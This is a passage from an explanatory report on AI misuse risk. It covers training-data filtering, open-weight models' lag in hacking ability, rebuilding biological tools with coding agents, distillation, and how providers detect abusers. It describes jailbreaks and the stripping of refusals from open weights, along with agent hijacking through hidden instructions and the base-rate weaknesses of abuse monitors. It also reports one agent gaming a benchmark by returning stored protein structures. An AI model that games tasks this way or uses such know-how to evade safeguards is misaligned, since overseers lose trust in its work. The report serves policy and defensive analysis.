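The new model improved on its predecessor by 47.7 percentage points with the cuts and would have improved by 57.2 without them. The cuts therefore prevented only about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability. They did double the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but a hacker who fails to exploit one flaw can try again or look for another. Anyone who wanted the missing 9.5 points could also have used DeepSeek's model.

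This filtering was much weaker than that in *Deep Ignorance*. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training, so Moonshot did not start again from filtered pretraining data. The new model presumably retained whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Filtering from the beginning might have achieved more.

There are good reasons to doubt that filtering a model's training data would prevent enough misuse. To exploit a software flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, notice where the program could go wrong, write something to test the idea, and revise it when the test fails. A programmer fixing the flaw does nearly the same things. A developer could remove every article about cyberattacks and still produce a model that does all of this well, because models learn these skills from ordinary code.

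Much of this skill also comes from practice. Moonshot credits K3.1 Pro's gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm reinforces whatever succeeded. A model that has practised finding and fixing software faults has practised much of what a hacker does, even if its developer filtered out documents about hacking and left out hacking exercises.

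These results fit the hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, such as the details of a laboratory method, but fails for general tendencies that a model can pick up from almost anything. Hacking involves both. Some attacks depend on specialised facts about a system, which a filter could remove, but a model with a search tool can look many of those up. Casper and colleagues still consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking without also limiting defensive security work. The Kimi result suggests that filtering can slightly reduce hacking ability, at least when a developer applies it late.

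Filtering also takes the removed knowledge away from defenders. The provider of a hosted model could avoid this by keeping the dangerous documents in a separate database that the model can consult only when working for a trusted user. Maiwald and colleagues mention another approach, in which the developer confines the knowledge to a small part of the model during training, then deletes that part from the public version and keeps a complete version for trusted users. Neither approach stops someone who has both the public weights and the missing data from combining them.

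### Testing the model an attacker would have

A developer that can't rely on guardrails surviving release can instead test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Acting as a well-equipped attacker, its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking and at dangerous biology tasks. They let the model browse the web for the biology tasks, so the test also covered the case where an attacker supplies information the model lacks.

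The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly better than open models already available for download. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for going ahead with the release.

Testing a model after fine-tuning it as an attacker would is a much better basis for a decision than testing it with its refusals intact, but developers rarely do it. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this before release. They also report that OpenAI's researchers found data filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, which suggests to them that success may depend on how a developer builds the filter.

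Such a test can show that a model is dangerous, but not the worst that anyone will ever do with it. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers, so it probably overestimated what they could do with the model in 2025. But released weights can't be withdrawn, and in later years attackers will have better fine-tuning methods and better tools to connect to the model.

The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. If every developer releases a model because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, the danger can grow a lot even though no single release seems to matter. By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was worse at hacking than an open model already available, so by this reasoning its release added little. Yet it solved more than twice as many of the hacking tasks as Moonshot's previous open model.

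## What can a malicious group build from published research alone?

A malicious group could probably use published research to build a small, specialised AI tool, but not a general-purpose model close to the best ones. Papers explain much of how companies train large models, but they can't supply the data, the computing power or most of the experience. The group also has little reason to build a general-purpose model, since it can download one and remove its refusals.

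Published research matters more when a developer deliberately keeps a tool private. Some developers of biological AI models publish a paper about a model but withhold the model, either to protect a product or to prevent misuse. Withholding a model prevents misuse only if readers can't rebuild it from the paper, and AI coding agents are making it easier to rebuild.

### What building a model takes

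| Input | What it is | How much of it is public |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The design of the network and the stages of its training | Most of it for many open-weight models, much less for leading closed ones |
| Code | The programs that carry out the method | General training software is free, but many developers keep their own code private |
| Data | The text, programs or measurements that the model learns from | Much of the raw material is public, but few developers publish their final selection |
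| Computing power | Specialised chips and the electricity to run them | Anyone with enough money can rent it |
| Practical know-how | Knowing which settings fail, why a training run has gone wrong and what to try next | Papers contain some of it, but staff carry most of it in their heads |

Even researchers with good intentions struggle to reproduce published AI work without its code and data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) describes attempts to reproduce 22 published AI studies. The researchers fully or partly succeeded with six of the seven studies that shared both code and data, but with only five of the other 15. The sample is small, and the studies were much simpler than a leading language model. But the results suggest that papers often leave out decisions that readers need and can find in the code.

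### What DeepSeek's reports gave away

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed accounts of how it built its models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights that the company considered comparable to the leading closed models of the time. The report gives the number of layers in the network (61), the size of each batch of training examples, and how strongly the training algorithm adjusted the weights at each stage. An experienced team could copy most of the design from it.

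The report gives much less detail about the data. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens and describes them in a few paragraphs. The company used more mathematics and programming than before, covered more languages and removed more repetition. A reader can't tell from that description which documents the company kept or how it chose them.

The best-known figure in DeepSeek's report is the model's training cost of $5.576 million, calculated from 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. On the company's 2,048 chips, training would have taken about 57 days. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips and performed no better. DeepSeek's published methods therefore seem to have made a model of this quality much cheaper for everyone to train.

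The $5.576 million covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and failed experiments. A group that copies the design avoids part of that expense but will still have failed experiments of its own. The total is affordable for a state or a very rich criminal organisation, but far beyond the means of most terrorist groups. A cloud company would probably also want to know who was renting 2,000 chips for two months.

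A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explained how the company had taught this model to reason. The training program gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, and collects 16 attempts. It then scores each attempt against the others:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. If all 16 attempts are correct or all are wrong, none is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

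This simple procedure raised the model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Other researchers immediately tried to copy it, but many got worse results at first. *DAPO* (March 2025), from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, stated that DeepSeek's report concealed key details and that the research community was still struggling to reproduce its results.

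The ByteDance and Tsinghua team then developed its own improvements. Its model, with 32 billion weights, scored 50 on the same competition and beat DeepSeek's model of that size with half as many training steps. The team also published its code and data. The omissions in DeepSeek's report therefore delayed capable researchers by about two months, after which anyone could download a working version. DeepSeek later released an expanded report with its training settings and the number of problems of each type, including 26,000 in mathematics.

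However, these replications covered only the last stage of training. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* says the method needs a very strong model to start from. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team used one that Alibaba had already trained and published. Without it, they would have had to do the expensive earlier training themselves.

The method also depends on answers that a computer can check. It therefore suits mathematics and much of programming better than laboratory biology, where testing whether a procedure works usually means carrying it out.

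### The price of GPT-2

Money is a weaker barrier every year. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

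By then, a copy of the full model was already public. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently been graduate students at Brown University, released it in August 2019. They built it from the published description with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had not released its training data either, so they collected similar web pages.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that the original took 32 chips running for a week, at $8 per chip-hour:

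32 × 168 hours × $8 ≈ $43,000

In January 2026, Karpathy trained a model that did slightly better on a set of standard tests. Training took about three hours on eight newer chips and cost about $73. The price had fallen almost 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

Falling costs help rich companies as well as small groups. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the relationship as

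p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where i is the money someone spends on computing, fₕ converts the money into a number of calculations, and fₐ converts the calculations into performance, p. Better chips improve fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ. As both improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

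Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today, and that the cost falls 2.5-fold a year, as GPT-2's did. After five years it costs about $1 million, and a group with that much money can train one too. By then, a company that still spends $1 billion on each model gets training that would cost almost $100 billion today, so it stays well ahead of the group.

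The company therefore encounters the dangerous ability years before the group does. Pilz and colleagues argue that society can prepare during this time, for example by using the stronger models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well where attack is easier than defence, as they think may be true of biotechnology. A model that can help someone make a weapon is no less useful to that person because a better model exists elsewhere.

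Their model also assumes that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains. In practice, leading companies widen the gap by keeping some of their best algorithms secret and spending more. Releasing weights narrows the gap by giving other people a trained model for free. Open models already trail closed ones by only months, so for general-purpose models, a group gains far more from downloading weights than from cheaper training.

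### Can coding agents supply the know-how?

Skilled labour used to be a large part of the difficulty of building from published research. Dozens of academics worked on retraining AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, to make an open version. Coding agents can now do some of this work.

In April 2025, OpenAI's PaperBench tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, and the best agent scored 21%. By 2026, agents could do all the engineering for a machine learning research project without human help, at least in small trials where they had several days and thousands of dollars of computing.

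Agents also do better when they have the code. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested two agents on a published social science study. The agents reliably reached its main conclusions from the description of the methods, but needed the original code to match all its numbers exactly. That precision matters to a scientist checking the study, but someone copying a tool needs only a version that works.

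### Rebuilding biological tools

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. Published in October 2026, it is the most direct test of whether a paper reveals enough for someone to rebuild the tool it describes. The researchers work at AISI and SecureBio, the non-profit that also took part in the study of filtered protein models.

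The researchers chose three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes an amino acid sequence that should fold into a given shape. RFdiffusion3, which is much more complicated, generates new protein structures. The third tool designs molecules, and its developers have published a paper but not the code or the weights. The researchers don't name it because it is commercially sensitive.

Each agent got either the paper's abstract or the whole paper, along with the training data, a way to measure its progress, and 12 hours on one data centre chip. The agents had no internet access. The researchers tested two closed models and two open-weight ones, with three attempts for each combination of model, tool and information. They had also wanted to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused.

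They scored each rebuilt tool on one measure, as a percentage of the original tool's score. For ProteinMPNN, the measure was how often the tool chose the same amino acid as the natural protein. For the molecule designer, it was the share of designs that were chemically valid. The table shows the average of three attempts.

| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | Molecule designer, abstract only | Molecule designer, full paper |
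|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% | 101.6% | 100.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% | 100.8% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 87.1% | 92.0% | 100.7% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (open-weight) | 67.9% | 76.7% | 100.5% | 99.9% |

An attempt cost about $19 on average for ProteinMPNN and $13 for the molecule designer, including use of the agent. When the researchers ran ProteinMPNN's official training code for the same 12 hours, it reached only 89% of the published performance. The agents were optimising for a single measure that the original developers had less reason to focus on, so scores above 100% don't mean the agents built better tools overall.

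No agent clearly succeeded with RFdiffusion3, even though the task covered only its simplest function. GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 100%, but only by returning known protein structures from a stored list instead of building a tool that generates new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempt scored 60%, but almost none of its proteins contained the flat sheets found in 98 of the original tool's 100 designs. Even the official code scored zero after 12 hours, so an agent with more computing power might have done better.

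Some agents may also have remembered the tools from their training. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, whose code has been public for years, but in only three of the 24 attempts at the molecule designer. The attempts at the molecule designer are therefore the best evidence about tools that developers withhold. However, its test was the easiest, with every agent scoring close to the maximum, and a chemically valid molecule may have no useful effect.

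### Does it help to withhold the tool and publish the paper?

These results weaken the case for relying on managed access, in which a developer lets only approved people use a tool. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose a tiered version and argue that it lets developers oversee how people use a tool as well as who uses it. But developers can't oversee a copy that someone else has built, and AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that reverse-engineering a closed tool from limited public information may undermine such safeguards.

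Publishing less detail may not help much. For ProteinMPNN, the agents averaged 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the whole paper. For the molecule designer, the full paper made no useful difference. To keep others from rebuilding a tool as simple as these, a developer might have to avoid announcing what it does, which would defeat the purpose of publishing.

However, the researchers gave every agent the training data, while a malicious group would have to find its own. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that controlling access to data deserves more attention as a way to reduce misuse.

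*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), illustrates the importance of data with AlphaFold 2. It estimates that training the model cost about $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. But the public database of protein structures used to train it took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. Because anyone can use that database, three graduate students at MIT needed only four months to build an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3. If the structures had been secret, no improvement in coding would have helped them.

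Withholding a dataset works only if others can't assemble it from public material. To test how much AI agents help, Lukosiute used one to restore knowledge missing from Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology. The work took one weekend in March 2026 and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. Researchers who had done the same thing earlier deliberately kept their virus data private, but the agent assembled a similar dataset from public records.

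The altered model became much better at predicting the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was smaller and could have been due to chance. Lukosiute could also use published training code that the earlier researchers had lacked, so the time saved wasn't entirely due to the agent. The GovAI researchers consider the risk from this particular model low, because other public models already do better on some of the tasks that matter for misuse. The experiment mainly shows a reduction in labour, since someone without biological training did in a weekend what had taken a specialist several weeks.

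Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck for harmful biological tools, but they are unsure. Some narrow abilities may need little data, and AI agents may get better at collecting information now scattered across many papers. They recommend controlling new datasets on viruses from families likely to cause pandemics before those datasets become public.

### Copying a model through its answers

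Someone with neither a model's weights nor a paper about it can still use its answers to train another model. This is called distillation. The developer sends many questions to a strong model, records the answers and fine-tunes a weaker model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek taught smaller models to reason this way, using about 800,000 examples from its own models, most of them worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

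Distillation requires an existing model to train on the original model's answers, and it transfers only the abilities that the questions draw out. But the copy runs without the original's classifiers and account checks, and it learns to refuse only if the training examples include refusals. Even if a provider blocks every question about weapons, an attacker can still copy general skill in programming or reasoning and use it for other purposes.

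American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence against DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

*DeepSeek-R1*, by contrast, reports that DeepSeek pretrained the underlying model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned from them indirectly, but says the company did not deliberately include such answers in the final phase of pretraining. Web pages like these could also explain why a Chinese model sometimes calls itself ChatGPT, which people often treat as proof of distillation.

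Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its count of exchanges is probably about right. It is harder to establish who controlled the accounts, and Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused, has not published records that would let outsiders check. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the examples DeepSeek used in one stage of training R1. Even if the accusation is true, copying Claude probably explains little of DeepSeek's progress, though it could have improved particular skills.

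A small malicious group could also try distillation, but it would need many accounts, and the provider might notice the pattern of questions. Distillation matters more for how quickly developers of open models catch up with the leaders.

### When does publishing help defenders more?

Computer security researchers have argued for decades that publishing a weakness makes people safer because it leads to a fix. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe concluded that AI researchers can't assume this applies to AI.

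In their analysis, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether the attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The same two factors apply to defenders, but defenders also need an effective solution to exist, someone to put effort into finding it, and the solution to reach everyone who is vulnerable.

An ordinary software flaw usually meets these conditions. Criminals may well find it themselves, the software company can write a fix, and an automatic update can deliver it to millions of computers. Text that imitates a human writer doesn't meet them, because no update can stop people from believing it. A dangerous biological virus is worse still, since developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes far longer than reading a paper.

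The case for publishing a jailbreak is stronger for a hosted model, which the provider can fix, than for an open-weight one. Publishing a way to remove an open model's refusals may persuade developers to test their next model more carefully before release, but it doesn't protect the current one.

A paper that only a few specialists could have turned into a working tool in 2020 may now be useful to any attacker with a coding agent. This strengthens the case against publishing, except where agents help defenders just as much.

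### What companies withheld in late 2026

In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

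Very few malicious groups have the computing power to train a leading model, so the readers who could have used that evidence are mainly rival companies and governments. Keeping it from them may slow a dangerous race, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. The redactions also hinder defenders in Shevlane and Dafoe's sense. Governments and other researchers need to know how fast AI is improving to prepare for it, and they have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important evidence.

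On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use.

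The case for secrecy is much stronger here. The weaknesses do not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, but organisations need time to replace the old algorithms. Even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish switching until the first half of 2027. An attacker who had the details could start work immediately, whereas publishing only the warning gives defenders a reason to hurry without revealing the method.

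Still, attackers can learn from the warning that there are weaknesses to find, and defenders who don't know which algorithms are weak can't decide which systems to replace first. The two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that another developer with a strong enough model could make them too. If that happens before the switch is complete, secrecy will have protected only the organisations that had already replaced their old algorithms.

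## How does wide deployment change the threat?

Wide deployment gives attackers more models to choose from and more victims for each weakness they find. It also lets them hide among a huge number of harmless users. The strongest guardrails still delay misuse, because a dangerous ability that first appears in a well-protected hosted model takes months to reach a model that anyone can download. The best measurements of this delay, called the capability lag, are for hacking.

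### How far behind are open models at hacking?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

The low end of the range comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. A technical person who knows little about security could do some of them, and the hardest usually require ten years' experience. On these tasks GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The high end comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was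 almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or just struggles to carry out a long plan.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model separately. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was about four months behind at hacking and six months overall. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations since April, earned 57%. GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on wording. It refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that just asked it to build an exploit.

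Later that month, AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested a newer open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. In the 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the top US models. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious result in that test is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. The top US models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

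Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A success rate of one in ten limits an attacker with a single target much more than one who can choose among thousands of companies.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of the gap. Its weights became public in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. It did so even though Moonshot had tried to filter hacking out of its training. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one small network in three of ten attempts,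 and Mythos 5 in two. Each success cost about $42.

AISI concludes that the lag between open and closed models has "broadly held". But the threat grows even if the lag stays constant, because open models keep gaining the abilities closed models had a few months earlier. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models have. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

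None of the simulated networks had human defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are therefore better evidence about neglected networks than about well-defended ones.

### Why do estimates of the lag differ?

Estimates for general ability vary even more than those for hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

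Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps a similar list in *Open-weight models*. It put open-weight models' average lag in general ability at four months in the first part of 2026. It estimates a lag of six to seven months in hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
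| AISI | Hacking, long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Judging furniture assembly from photos | Best available | About 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 2 months |
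| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, at release | 6 months |

Some of the variation is real, because developers are better at some skills than others. GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders at hacking than in general ability. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure but far behind at building exploits. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's gap. If a closed model's guardrails block answers about hacking, a model distilled from it will learn less about hacking than about everything else. This is a guess about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, but if it is right, guardrails on hosted models slow the spread of dangerous skills as well as limiting their direct use.

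How GLM-5.3 compares with closed models also depends on the test. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months is for the same model but comes from an index that combines several hacking tests.

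Open models also tend to look better on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged closed models by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intends it. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. The model nearly matched the best closed models on public mathematics tests, but every model scored above 94% on those, which left little room for a gap. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

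Interconnects AI likewise found open models far behind on a few unusual benchmarks and less reliable on long tasks. An attacker usually has to take many steps in an unfamiliar system, so the longer estimates may better indicate how soon open models will become useful for a difficult attack.

All these figures measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first open one is longer than the measured lag, but outsiders can use the extra time only if the company warns them.

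### How soon can ordinary computers run them?

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The leading open models are far too large for such a card. Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", meaning roughly three trillion weights, which would take up about six terabytes. Even compressed, they would far exceed a home computer's memory.

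Most attackers don't need to own the hardware, though. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one run of its 32-step attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models. Suppliers of rented computing power may keep logs, so the extra months before a model fits on a home computer matter mainly for attackers who want nobody else to have a record of what they did.

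### Finding a few attackers among a billion users

Hosted models have the opposite problem. The provider can watch its users, but almost all of them are harmless.

Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and that one in 100,000 has serious ill intent, which makes 12,000 people. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are assumptions, and nobody knows the true share of users with ill intent. The detector raises 10,800 true alarms and about 1.2 million false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is true. In symbols,

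share of alarms that are true = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of users with ill intent (0.00001), d is the share of them that the detector catches (0.9), and f is the share of harmless users it wrongly flags (0.001). The result is about 0.9%.

This detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless people, but it does badly because there are almost 100,000 harmless users for each attacker. If only one user in ten million had ill intent, it would raise 108 true alarms and still about 1.2 million false ones.

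A provider can improve the result by checking the flagged users again. The table assumes that each further check catches 90% of the remaining attackers, wrongly flags 1% of the remaining harmless users, and makes its mistakes independently of the earlier checks.

| Checks | Attackers flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,800 | About 1,200,000 | 0.9% |
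| Two | 9,720 | About 12,000 | 45% |
| Three | 8,748 | About 120 | 99% |

After three checks, almost every remaining alarm is true, but the provider has missed 3,252 of the 12,000 attackers, or 27%, because each check clears some attackers along with the innocent people.

The assumption that the two checks make independent errors is also too generous. If the first check flags a virologist for asking about pathogens, any other check that reads the same messages will probably flag them too. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the harmless users instead of 1%, about 600,000 would remain and only 1.6% of alarms would be true. A useful second check needs different evidence, such as a verified employer or the user's behaviour over several weeks.

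Staff can make that judgement, but only for a limited number of cases. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, the first check alone would create about 200,000 hours of work. A provider with that workload every week would need about 5,000 full-time reviewers. If it added a second automated check that performed as in the table, it would need about 90.

How accurate a check must be depends on what the provider does when it flags someone. Blocking one answer is a minor inconvenience to a harmless user, so a provider can do it on weak evidence. Banning everyone whom the first check flagged would remove 1.2 million harmless people from the service, and reporting them to the police would be far worse.

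### Attackers can move to the weakest capable model

An attacker can switch to any model that is good enough for the job. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that jailbreaking the best model costs $14,000, jailbreaking a slightly weaker one costs $300, and a downloaded open model with its refusals removed costs nothing to unlock. The attacker has to pay $14,000 only for tasks that neither of the other models can do. Doubling that price protects the public only against those tasks, and there are fewer of them each time an open model improves.

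This is a practical concern because safeguards differ between developers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind in capability, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

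Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, make the same case about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai at first gave only to selected security partners. They work at Anthropic, which had restricted Mythos Preview in April because it could build complete exploits. About five months later, they judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests and never worked on the protected Claude models. Anthropic stands to gain from this comparison, but researchers at Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build attacks and met no refusals from any company hosting it.

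Price draws attackers in the same direction. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Claude, an attacker could make more than 40 with DeepSeek.

Nobody can recall released copies of a model, so the supply of capable models without enforceable guardrails only grows. Developers can't enforce new rules on those copies either. In December 2026, according to Martin, Anthropic announced a ban on encryption-breaking work with Claude that covers every customer. Moonshot couldn't enforce such a ban on downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

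### Resold access hides the user

Some attackers want a hosted model because it is stronger than anything they can download, but they can't open an account or don't want to use their own name. They can buy access from a reseller, which sends customers' requests through its own accounts with the provider. The provider sees the reseller's name, payment details and location, but has no direct way to know who wrote each request.

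Reselling undermines several guardrails. An identity check verifies the wrong person, and a ban only removes an account that the reseller can replace. Reselling also hides patterns. Suppose an attacker sends 50 suspicious requests through a reseller who spreads them evenly over 100 accounts. Each request then sits among other customers' ordinary work, and no account has more than one. A rule that suspends an account after five suspicious requests would not suspend any of them.

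Some reselling is legitimate. Many businesses build apps on hosted models, and to the provider their traffic also looks like one customer asking about many unrelated things. A provider can require these businesses to pass on a code for each user, so that it can link one person's requests without learning the person's name. A criminal reseller would invent the codes. Of the layers of protection, reselling weakens classifiers least, because they assess the content of a request and work the same way whoever sent it.

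### One weakness, many victims

A product built on an AI model inherits the model's weaknesses along with its abilities. If a thousand companies build assistants on one model, a jailbreak that works on the model may work on many of the assistants, though each company's filters and settings will stop some attempts.

The danger is greater for agents that read email and documents, because an attacker can hide instructions there to make the agent work for them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly known forms of this attack, called agent hijacking, and none worked. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed ones. An attacker who develops a new attack on a widely used model can send it to every business that uses the model, so it's worth spending more on the attack than any one victim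 would justify.

AI also makes it easier to exploit weaknesses in other widely used software. A published security fix can show attackers where the flaw is before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether AI could exploit this delay in Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. Using only information available at the time, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from anyone who visited the attacker's web page.

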